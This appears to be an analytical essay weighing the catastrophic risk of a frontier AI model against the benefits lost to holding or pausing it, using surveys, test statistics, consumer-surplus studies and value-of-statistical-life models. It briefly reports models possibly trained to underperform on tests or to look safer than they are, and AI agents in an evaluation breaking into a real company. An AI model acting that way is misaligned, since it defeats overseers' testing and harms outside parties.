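*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to having a large panel compare catastrophic risk with and without precautions. It asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over 2025 to 2030. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10 percent, including the risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks. The panel evidently believes that precautions help, but a drop from 11 to 9 percent counts the same as one from 50 to 1, so the counts don't show how much the risks fell. The experts also considered a package of mitigations, not a pause specifically, and a $100 billion loss is far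 less severe than human extinction.

Comparing forecasts that assume a pause with forecasts that assume none can also mislead, because governments are more likely to impose a pause when there are frightening signs of danger. Catastrophes could be more common in worlds with a pause than in worlds without one, even if every pause reduced the risk. Estimating the effect of a pause requires asking forecasters about the same world both with and without it.

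### What tests and incidents can show

Developers test models before release and publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safeguards. These tests are good at showing that a danger exists, since a model that breaks into a well-defended test network even once has the ability to do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right instructions. A developer could also train a model to underperform on a test. The AI Futures Project considers this a risk for any rule tied to measured capabilities, though it expects auditors to be able to detect it.

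Tests are much weaker at showing that a failure is rare. If a model misbehaves at rate p, the chance of no misbehaviour in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so after n trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a month, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a month. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight-hours. Confirming that by testing alone would take 3 billion flight-hours without a catastrophe.

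Even these limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand versions of one scenario may amount to only a few independent trials. Criminals also keep trying requests until they find one that works, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests offers little protection against them.

Safety tests can narrow the estimate of how often a model fails, but they do not measure the probability that a failure leads to a catastrophe. The hazard depends equally on both. With 30,000 failures a month, the monthly hazard is 0.00003 if one failure in a billion leads to a catastrophe, and 0.03 if one in a million does. People have to judge this probability from what they know about defences, human oversight and how much a model can do before someone notices.

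Real incidents reveal failures that testers did not think to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who had assigned almost no probability to AI agents attacking a real company during a test should have raised their estimate. But a single incident in a year gives only a rough idea of how often similar break-ins would happen. At 95 percent confidence, the long-run average could be anywhere from one every forty years to more than five a year. The rate of catastrophes from such break-ins would be lower, because most would not lead to one.

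Outside reviews have not yet provided the quantitative risk estimates that a legal cap on risk would require. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a risk report on frontier companies, based partly on information the companies shared, but the AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no such estimates.

### How much safety a month of research buys

Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research lowers later hazard. It determines whether a long hold achieves more than a short one, but Gan points out that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. Gan also cites Amodei's view that current models have greatly raised the productivity of this research within a few years. That may well be true, but we can't work out the current rate from the increase without knowing the original rate.

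Gan's own model assumes that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He chose that rate so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, matching the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the rate is derived from the group's judgment. If research were half as productive, the same arithmetic would leave the risk at about 57 percent, and the pause would avoid 18 percentage points of risk instead of 35.

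The natural way to measure safety productivity is to give human or automated researchers some known failures and count how many they fix. Suppose a team of AI models receives ten failures and removes eight in a month. If those ten failures account for 30 percent of the total hazard in equal shares, the team has removed 24 percent of it. If they account for 2 percent, the team has removed 1.6 percent. The success rate is 80 percent in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to determine how much of the total hazard the team removed.

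The smaller figure is more plausible than it may seem. Researchers choose failures they can reproduce and score, but the failures that matter most for a catastrophe may appear only in stronger models or when a model has real power. Some fixes may also hide a problem. The AI Futures Project wants companies to disclose whether their training put pressure on models to appear safer than they are, because such training can improve test results without lowering the hazard. The evidence would be more convincing if fixes worked on failures the researchers had never seen, or if fixes developed on a weaker model still worked on a stronger one.

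Safety research can also increase risk by advancing capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building its successor. Estimates should therefore subtract this added risk from the protection that safety research provides.

### The case against using these numbers

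A sceptic can object that probabilities like these are too arbitrary to base policy on. The AI Futures Project made up its central figures for illustration. Survey answers depend on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that median forecasts differed by more than 69 years depending on whether researchers were asked about the full automation of labour or about machines that could do most human jobs. Nobody can check the forecasters' record on AI catastrophes, since none has happened. A number can also look better supported than it is once it has spread. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey question, but their answer adds little independent evidence because they learned largely from human writing in which such estimates circulate.

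An official risk estimate would also be vulnerable to lobbying. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and admits that it is hard to build an institution that can resist them. A biased assessor may be harder to expose than a company that breaks a limit on computing power, because bias in a judgment is difficult to prove.

These objections are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but the developer still has to judge how much risk a hold avoids. In the first section's invented example, a three-month hold forgoes $12 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The hold is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.12 percentage points, its break-even risk reduction. A developer who counts everyone's costs and releases the model at once is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that,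 even if no one has estimated it.

The sceptic can correctly answer that an implied number is no better founded than a stated one, but stating the number shows what the disagreement is about. Someone who puts the entire risk at 0.1 percent must reject the hold, because even eliminating that risk would not justify it. Someone who accepts the 1.4-point reduction in the three-month example above should support the hold unless that estimate is about twelve times too high. The two can make progress without agreeing on a probability by asking whether defenders would repair their networks in three months, and whether the safety team would find anything it could not have fixed after release.

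## Estimating the benefits lost to delay

The $12 billion that the three-month hold forgoes in the earlier example is an invented figure. To replace it with an estimate, the developer has to compare a future in which it releases its model now with one in which it holds the model back. If b₀(t) is the benefit that people get from AI in month t after an immediate release, and b₁(t) is the benefit they get with the hold, the loss is the sum of

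b₀(t) − b₁(t)

over every month in which the two differ, discounted if later benefits count for less. The sum includes the months after the hold ends, when people may catch up or may still be behind.

### Postponed and destroyed benefits

Delay only postpones a benefit if people can get the same thing later, but otherwise the benefit is lost. Suppose a company plans to have the new model rewrite its old software, which would save $100 million in programmers' pay. If the company waits six months for a pause to end, it loses about $1.5 million at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. If it needs the work done sooner and pays programmers instead, it loses the whole $100 million. An estimate that treats every benefit as lost can therefore be more than sixty times too high if people would in fact wait.

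Services in continuous use fall in between. A student who gets a better tutor in October instead of July permanently loses three months of better teaching but still benefits from October onward.

The loss also depends on whether the next model is delayed too. Suppose the held model is worth $4 billion a month more than existing ones, and a successor due in 24 months will add another $6 billion a month. If the successor arrives on time, a three-month hold costs $12 billion. If the successor also slips by three months, people lose a further $18 billion two years from now, for a total of $30 billion. When a restriction pushes back every later model, the undiscounted loss is the length of the delay in months times the level that monthly benefits eventually reach. A development pause can therefore cost more than a deployment pause of the same length, even though customers lose nothing at first.

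### What people lose when existing models stay in use

Pausing one new model deprives users only of its advantage over older models. The best estimate of what AI is worth to consumers measures a larger loss, that of all AI tools. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists used the share who accepted each amount to estimate that, in March 2026, users would want $124.50 on average, with a median of about $11. Across 115 million users, that average implies a consumer surplus (what a service is worth to its users beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year.

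The answers were hypothetical, which may have distorted them. The total also caps the value to each user at $500, although 12 percent of users refused that amount.

At this rate, taking away every AI tool for three months would cost American users $43 billion. The study also allows a rough guess at the cost of holding back one model. The monthly value per user rose by $26.50 in eight months, from $98 in July 2025, which adds about $3 billion a month across all users. If better models caused the whole rise, and the held model is as large an improvement as those eight months brought, a three-month hold would cost about $9 billion, a fifth of the cost of withdrawing every tool. Some of the rise probably came from users' practice, which would lower the estimate, but including employers' gains and everyone outside the United States would raise it.

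More recent data suggest that the average user may lose little if the next model is delayed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026, but all of the growth since March came from additional users, and the value per user fell slightly. Newer models may have added little for ordinary users in those months. It's also possible that the newest users value AI less and bring the average down.

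Many businesses don't use the newest models either. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports on a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, conducted when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's latest model. Only 46 percent of OpenAI's customers used it or its Pro version, and many companies kept older models that worked well enough. But 75 percent of Anthropic's customers used Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, and a16z's own report on the survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, credits Anthropic's growth to these advanced models. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, claims that most business customers don't use state-of-the-art models and expects them to keep adopting AI during a slowdown. The survey partly supports her claim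 for OpenAI's customers but contradicts it for Anthropic's.

Software developers are quicker to upgrade. A venture capital firm quoted in PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* found that 66 percent of them had upgraded to newer models from the same provider, and said that switching takes weeks. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, likewise found that use of a new model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rises fast and levels off within weeks. He also found that some releases mostly attract new users while others mostly replace existing models. Delaying a model that would mostly replace existing ones sacrifices less benefit, because its users already have something similar.

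The benefits lost to a hold differ just as much between uses. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find that demand for intelligence varies widely across applications. A shop whose chatbot answers routine questions loses nothing from a hold, while a laboratory with a problem only the new model can solve loses a great deal. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, reports that users tend to stay with a model once they find one that fits an important job. For these users, the first model that can do the job matters far more than later improvements.

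Slow uptake can limit the benefits lost to a hold, but how much depends on what customers do while they wait. Suppose use of a new model would rise evenly to its full level over a year and stay there until a successor replaces it on a fixed date. If customers prepare during a three-month hold and are back on their original schedule the day it ends, they lose early use equal to about 11 days at the full level. If they start preparing only at release, they lose three months at the full level.

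A hold of fixed length also takes up a larger share of a model's useful life than it used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in 108,000 scientific papers. Scientists adopted models released before 2020 over three to four years, but their use of models released after 2022 peaks within one to two years.

### From more code to more useful software

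The best measurements of what AI adds to people's work come from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool, over the 30 weeks after adoption, with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers in the same year might have been using AI undetected.

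| Outcome | Increase with all AI tools combined |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of changes to code) | 180 percent |
| Projects worked on | 50 percent |
| Releases (finished versions) | 30 percent |

The economists also checked four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Estimating forgone benefits from the amount of code would therefore overstate them several times over.

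Demirer and colleagues put the difference down to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, combine it and publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with equal weights, where c is code and h is human effort,

output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

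If code and reviewing both start at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. Holding back a model that only writes more code would therefore lose little output, but holding back one that could also take over the reviewing might lose much more.

Developers may adopt AI tools just when they are busy, which would exaggerate the effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using two tools that do not use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the packaging tool Docker raised them by 23 percent. AI agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 109 percent, so the increase in coding is probably real. The figure for releases is less certain because it is based on the minority of developers who had published releases before, and the data leave out software that companies build for their own use.

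One result from the study supports looser limits. Among early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the gain in commits levelled off under two successive models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Programmers can therefore get much less done during a few months without the newest model, even if only part of the extra work would have become finished software.

Company profits show less of an effect. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty percent said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said that it had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. That share was about the same a year earlier, even though models had improved since then. This suggests that a delay of a few months would cost the typical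 firm little profit. But firms that were already profiting from AI may have gained more, and when competition forces firms to pass savings on, customers benefit even though profits stay flat.

Economists disagree about how large these gains will be. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that very large economy-wide gains are hard to derive from the tasks current models are meant to do. He also quotes Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains".

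### The health-delay argument

None of these measurements includes faster scientific discovery, which may be the largest benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their total leaves out any change in the pace of discovery. Bostrom expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost. Until then, he writes, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If a restriction delays such treatments, people will die who would otherwise have lived.

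The number of lives lost is roughly

170,000 × s × k × T,

where T is the length of the hold in days, s is the share of deaths that the new treatments would prevent, and k is the share of the hold that actually delays the treatments. The table shows the result for a three-month hold at invented values of s and k.

| Share of deaths prevented (s) | Treatments arrive three months late (k = 1) | Treatments arrive nine days late (k = 0.1) |
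|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 1,500 | 150 |
| 1 percent | 155,000 | 15,000 |
| 50 percent | 7.7 million | 770,000 |

Health benefits make up most of the total even when s is tiny. At $10 million per statistical life, the $9 billion that American consumers might lose in three months is equivalent to about 900 lives, or ten a day. If the hold delays treatments by its full length, the health benefits lost exceed that consumer loss when the model would prevent more than one death in 17,000.

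It is hard to say whether a given model would prevent that many deaths, because nobody has a count of deaths prevented by frontier models comparable to the GitHub data. Drug development also has a bottleneck like the one in software, because each promising drug a model finds must still go through years of trials, and most fail. If trials are the bottleneck, finding more candidates adds little.

If a three-month hold makes a drug start its trials three months late, the drug also reaches patients three months late, even when trials take ten years. As many people die waiting as if the trials had been short, but those deaths happen further in the future. The loss is smaller when the hold delays the drug by less than three months, for example because trial sites are full anyway, because researchers could find the same drug a month later with an existing model, or because the developer gives medical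 researchers access during the hold.

The largest gains Bostrom describes depend on when superintelligence arrives, which a deployment pause may barely affect. If the developer keeps using the withheld model to build its successors, superintelligence may arrive almost as soon as it would without the pause, though lost revenue could slow the research somewhat. A development pause delays superintelligence directly. The argument from delayed health benefits is therefore much stronger against a long development pause than against a three-month hold on one model.

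The number of years lost with each death also differs between the two cases. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation would keep everyone's death rate at about 0.07 percent a year, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties, which gives an average of 1,400 more years of life. A person who dies a month before such medicine arrives loses all of those years, while an 80-year-old whom an ordinary new drug would have saved might lose five or ten.

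### Market losses

A slowdown could also cause large stock market losses. According to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, the S&P 500 has gained nearly $33 trillion since late 2022, most of it from companies that depend on AI. After the leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, an index of chipmakers stood 19 percent below its June peak. NDTV reports that these calls helped end a tentative recovery, but rising interest rates and cheaper Chinese models also worried investors, so it is unclear how much of the fall the calls caused.

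Most of a fall in share prices is not itself a loss to society. If an investor sells chip shares for $100 and they then drop to $81, the buyer loses $19 that the seller would have lost. When customers who cannot get the held model pay a competitor instead, the competitor gains the revenue the developer loses, and society loses only the difference in what the customers get. A slowdown could even raise developers' profits. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that they would earn more by selling the models they already have than by training new ones. Some of the fall in share prices does reflect services that people will not get, but adding the fall to an estimate that already includes those services would count them twice.

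Real losses occur when workers, buildings or machines stand idle. NDTV cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for about half of the roughly 2 percent growth in the American economy over the past year. If that investment merely stopped growing, and nothing replaced it, growth would fall by about one percentage point. Four technology companies are expected to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, and they increasingly have to borrow. A sudden stop could leave data centres half built and loans unpaid, and the damage could spread to firms outside AI. Over time, much of the labour and electricity would go to other uses. A short, announced hold on one model is unlikely to do such damage, but a long pause across the industry could.

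### Who bears the cost

Users bear most of the loss when consumer AI services are delayed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American users' surplus in 2025 was $116 billion, about eight times the $14.2 billion that AI companies were expected to earn from consumers worldwide.

The loss is also concentrated among heavy users. The median regular user values AI at about $37 a month more than an infrequent user. Among businesses, OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top tenth of firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical firms. In McKinsey's survey, 40 percent of large organisations were using AI agents at scale, compared with 22 percent of smaller ones. The loss from a hold on all use of the newest model therefore falls mainly on large firms. If the developer exempts a few trusted customers, which are likely to be large, small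 firms and individuals bear a larger share of the loss.

Delaying new medicines harms the old and the seriously ill the most. A patient with five months to live will not get a drug that is six months away, while a healthy 30-year-old can usually wait for it.

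## Comparing avoided risk and lost benefits in one unit

A developer that has estimated both sides of the decision cannot apply the marginal condition until they are in one unit. For example, a hold might lower each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by half a percentage point, but also reduce each person's income by $900 and delay a new drug by a few months. American agencies face the same problem when they decide how much companies must spend on cleaner air or safer cars. They solve it with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which converts small risks of death into money.

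### How agencies estimate and use the VSL

An agency multiplies the VSL by the number of deaths that a rule would prevent. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly risk of death for 50 million people by one in a million, preventing 50 deaths a year. At $10 million each, this is worth $500 million a year, so the rule passes if it costs less than that per year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

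Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) either by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death or by observing what they do, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* For example, people buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,000 a year more than a similar safe job, the VSL is $10 million. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies mainly on surveys.

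In *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman sides with the economist Peter Dorman, who argues that there is no evidence that workers demand higher pay for more dangerous jobs. Readers of Gelman's blog replied with newer studies that do find a wage premium for risk. One reader added that even a well-measured premium may be a poor measure of how workers value their lives, because people often misjudge small probabilities.

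Official US figures for the value of a statistical life have risen steadily. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which Shulman and Thornley adjust to about $12.2 million for 2021. EPA applies the same value regardless of age or income. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double the value for children, and a Federal Register notice (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi's reply that there was "no sound rationale" for this.

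An agency can also leave lives out of the calculation. Gelman quotes a January 2026 report in The New York Times that the EPA had stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by its limits on fine particles and ozone, and now counts only what the limits cost companies. Leaving those lives out has the same effect as valuing them at zero. A government that imposed a pause without counting the forgone benefits would make the same error in the opposite direction.

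### How much to spend on AI safety

Charles Jones applied the value of a statistical life (VSL) to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with Covid, when the United States lost about 4 percent of a year's GDP, through both voluntary caution and government orders, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI carries at least as large a risk over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

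Jones acknowledges that the comparison is only a rough guide and does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the sacrifice, so dividing one figure by the other does not give the price of a life saved. Covid also killed mostly old people, while an AI catastrophe could kill people of every age.

His second calculation uses the VSL directly. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

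But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and no one knows how to do that. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, by Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, makes this point. The right amount to spend per person is about $100,000 times the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If a 1 percent rise in spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent, effectiveness is 0.01 and the right amount is only $1,000 per person.

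Jones's full model therefore includes a formula for effectiveness. If society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending a full year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. Spending that much would then lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones has no data on φ or ξ, so he tries many values.

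| Assumption | Best spending in Jones's model, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 | 8.3 percent |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 percent |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| Danger arrives in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 percent |
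| One future generation counts too | 29.5 percent |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations. In another 33 percent it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

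However, the baseline result does not fit the $100,000 figure. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000 at $100,000 a percentage point. This is probably because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending as a share of ten years' income, which makes spending look about ten times cheaper than it is.

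In Jones's baseline, the first dollar spent on reducing AI risk avoids only about 40 cents of harm, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the lower of the median answers in surveys of AI researchers, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion holds only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in his baseline.

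More effective spending is quite plausible, because researchers would normally try the most promising ideas first, whereas in Jones's formula the first billion dollars buys hardly more safety than the thousandth. His August 2025 slides end with the more modest claim that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. With 340 million Americans and a VSL of $10 million, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered each person's risk by 0.003 percentage points.

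### The ordinary case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by considering specific measures with estimated costs. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use, and argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if governments care only about people alive today.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 percent over a decade, which gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one. They then propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and that they believe would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

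The benefit follows in three steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 statistical lives.
2. At $7 million each, the bottom of DOT's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

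The package therefore passes by a wide margin, even on assumptions chosen to be unfavorable to it. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. With the risk reduction Shulman and Thornley consider most likely, 0.5 points, the benefit is more than five times the cost. If they also use DOT's central VSL and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

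The result is less secure if we count years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per healthy year of life, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. The size of the reduction is also a judgment, since nobody has measured it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and they may be right.

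Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 1.3 percent of a year's GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction at least twenty times as large. Part of the difference may come from the kind of danger, because most of their money goes to familiar measures against pandemics, such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. They allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Their argument therefore strongly supports spending against catastrophes in general, but it is weaker evidence about how much spending can reduce AI risk.

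### Why a spending result does not settle a pause

Jones asks how much to spend on safety if AI development goes ahead. In his model, AI raises people's incomes no matter how much they spend on safety. Safety spending leaves them less to consume, but it doesn't delay new medicines. A pause may need little public money, but its main drawback is that it delays everything the paused AI would have provided. Finding that safety research is worth 5 percent of GDP therefore doesn't show that a pause costing the same amount is worthwhile, because the pause might avoid much less risk, or much more.

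Lashkari doubts that spending and slowing down are fully separate choices, since most proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risk also affect how AI develops. A thorough safety test, for instance, costs money and takes time. The distinction still matters for the developer with the finished model. If $1 billion of extra research during a normal release would remove as much risk as a three-month hold that forgoes $12 billion in benefits, the research is the better choice. But if the danger is that criminals will misuse the model next week, research that takes a year cannot replace a hold.

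Jones's slides list slowing down while investing in safety research as one possible strategy and focusing on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, as another, but he doesn't choose between them. Shulman and Thornley's package doesn't include a pause, and they warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of consumer goods and cures.

The same dollar value of risk reduction applies to pauses as to spending. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, cutting everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, whether the cut comes from research, a pause or better network security. Comparing options then requires estimating how much each one reduces the risk and what benefits are lost.

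### An invented example with four options

Suppose a government must choose among four options for a new model. For each option, the table gives each resident's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe and the number of benefit-years lost. A benefit-year is one year of the model's full service to everyone. Staged release loses 0.2 of a benefit-year because some people wait for access.

| Option | Chance of dying in an AI catastrophe | Benefit-years lost | Points avoided per extra benefit-year lost |
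|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 2.0 percent | 0 | |
| Staged release | 1.5 percent | 0.2 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Six-month hold | 1.3 percent | 0.5 | 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67 |
| Two-year pause | 1.0 percent | 2.0 | 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2 |

The last column compares each option with the one above it. Moving from full to staged release avoids 0.5 points of risk and loses 0.2 benefit-years, a rate of 2.5 points per benefit-year. Moving from the hold to the pause avoids another 0.3 points but loses another 1.5 benefit-years, a rate of only 0.2 points per benefit-year.

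The government should keep tightening as long as this rate is higher than the value of a benefit-year, expressed in percentage points of mortality risk. GDP is $87,000 per person and the model would add 2 percent, so a benefit-year brings each person $1,740. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, people would pay $1,740 to avoid a risk of death of 1,740 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.017 percentage points.

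The model may also save lives. About 0.9 percent of residents die each year. If the model cut mortality by a tenth, a benefit-year would avoid another 0.09 points of risk, for a total of 0.107 points (0.09 plus 0.017). If it cut mortality by half, the total would be 0.467 points (0.45 plus 0.017). These health gains are already measured as changes in the risk of death, so they don't depend on the VSL.

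- *No health gain.* The value is 0.017, below all three rates, so the two-year pause is best.
- *Mortality falls by a tenth.* The value is 0.107, still below 0.2, so the pause is best again.
- *Mortality falls by half.* The value is 0.467, which is below 0.67 but above 0.2, so the government should stop at the six-month hold.

Calculating the total loss under each option gives the same answers. The total loss, in percentage points, is the risk of dying in a catastrophe plus the number of benefit-years lost times the value of each benefit-year.

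| Option | No health gain | Mortality falls by a tenth | Mortality falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Staged release | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Six-month hold | 1.31 | 1.35 | **1.53** |
| Two-year pause | **1.03** | **1.21** | 1.93 |

The totals also show the loss from choosing the wrong policy. If mortality falls by half, staged release is 0.06 points worse than the hold, while the two-year pause is 0.40 points worse, or about $40,000 per person.

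If all four risks are a tenth as large as the government estimated, the three rates fall to 0.25, 0.067 and 0.02, while the value of a benefit-year stays the same.

| Health gain | Best option with the original risks | Best option with risks a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two-year pause | Two-year pause, barely |
| Mortality falls by a tenth | Two-year pause | Staged release |
| Mortality falls by half | Six-month hold | Full release |

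Pausing is still better if there is no health gain, but only by 0.004 points, or about $400 per person. With a health gain, the smaller risks justify much looser limits. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten, so people who accept the same VSL and expect the same benefits can reasonably disagree about whether to release the model or pause it.

### Break-even risk reduction

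A government that doesn't trust its risk estimates can work out the break-even risk reduction instead. In this example, it is the benefit-years lost times the value of a benefit-year. If the model would cut mortality by a tenth, replacing the six-month hold with the two-year pause has a break-even of

1.5 × 0.107 = 0.16 percentage points.

The example assumes that the pause avoids 0.3 points of risk, nearly twice the amount needed to justify it. In the version with smaller risks, only 0.13 points remain after the hold, so the pause could not make up for the lost benefits even if it made the model perfectly safe. The government can reach this conclusion without estimating how much safety research the pause would produce.

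The pause has to be compared with the next-best option, as with the third month of testing in the first section's example. If it is compared with full release instead, the same pause avoids one point of risk and needs to avoid only 0.21 points to break even, so it seems to avoid almost five times as much risk as it needs to.

### What would change the answer

The result in this example depends less on the VSL than one might expect from the debate over how to measure it. With the original risks and no health gain, the pause is the best option for any VSL above $870,000, so replacing $10 million with DOT's $14.2 million doesn't change the best option. With risks a tenth as large, the threshold rises to $8.7 million, and a VSL of $7 million would favour the hold.

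Governments may in practice value lives at less than $870,000 when the danger is extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examined American spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion of it halved the risk of a devastating impact, which lowered each American's chance of dying in one over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. Across 340 million people, this implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. At $750,000 per life, the example with no health gain would favour the hold over the pause.

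Chevalier suggests that spending on asteroid defence may be low because people find a small risk of extinction hard to judge, or because they actually see extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths. Each country may also be leaving others to pay. She notes that 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, so low spending does not prove that the public cares little about the danger, and it is limited evidence of how much governments should spend.

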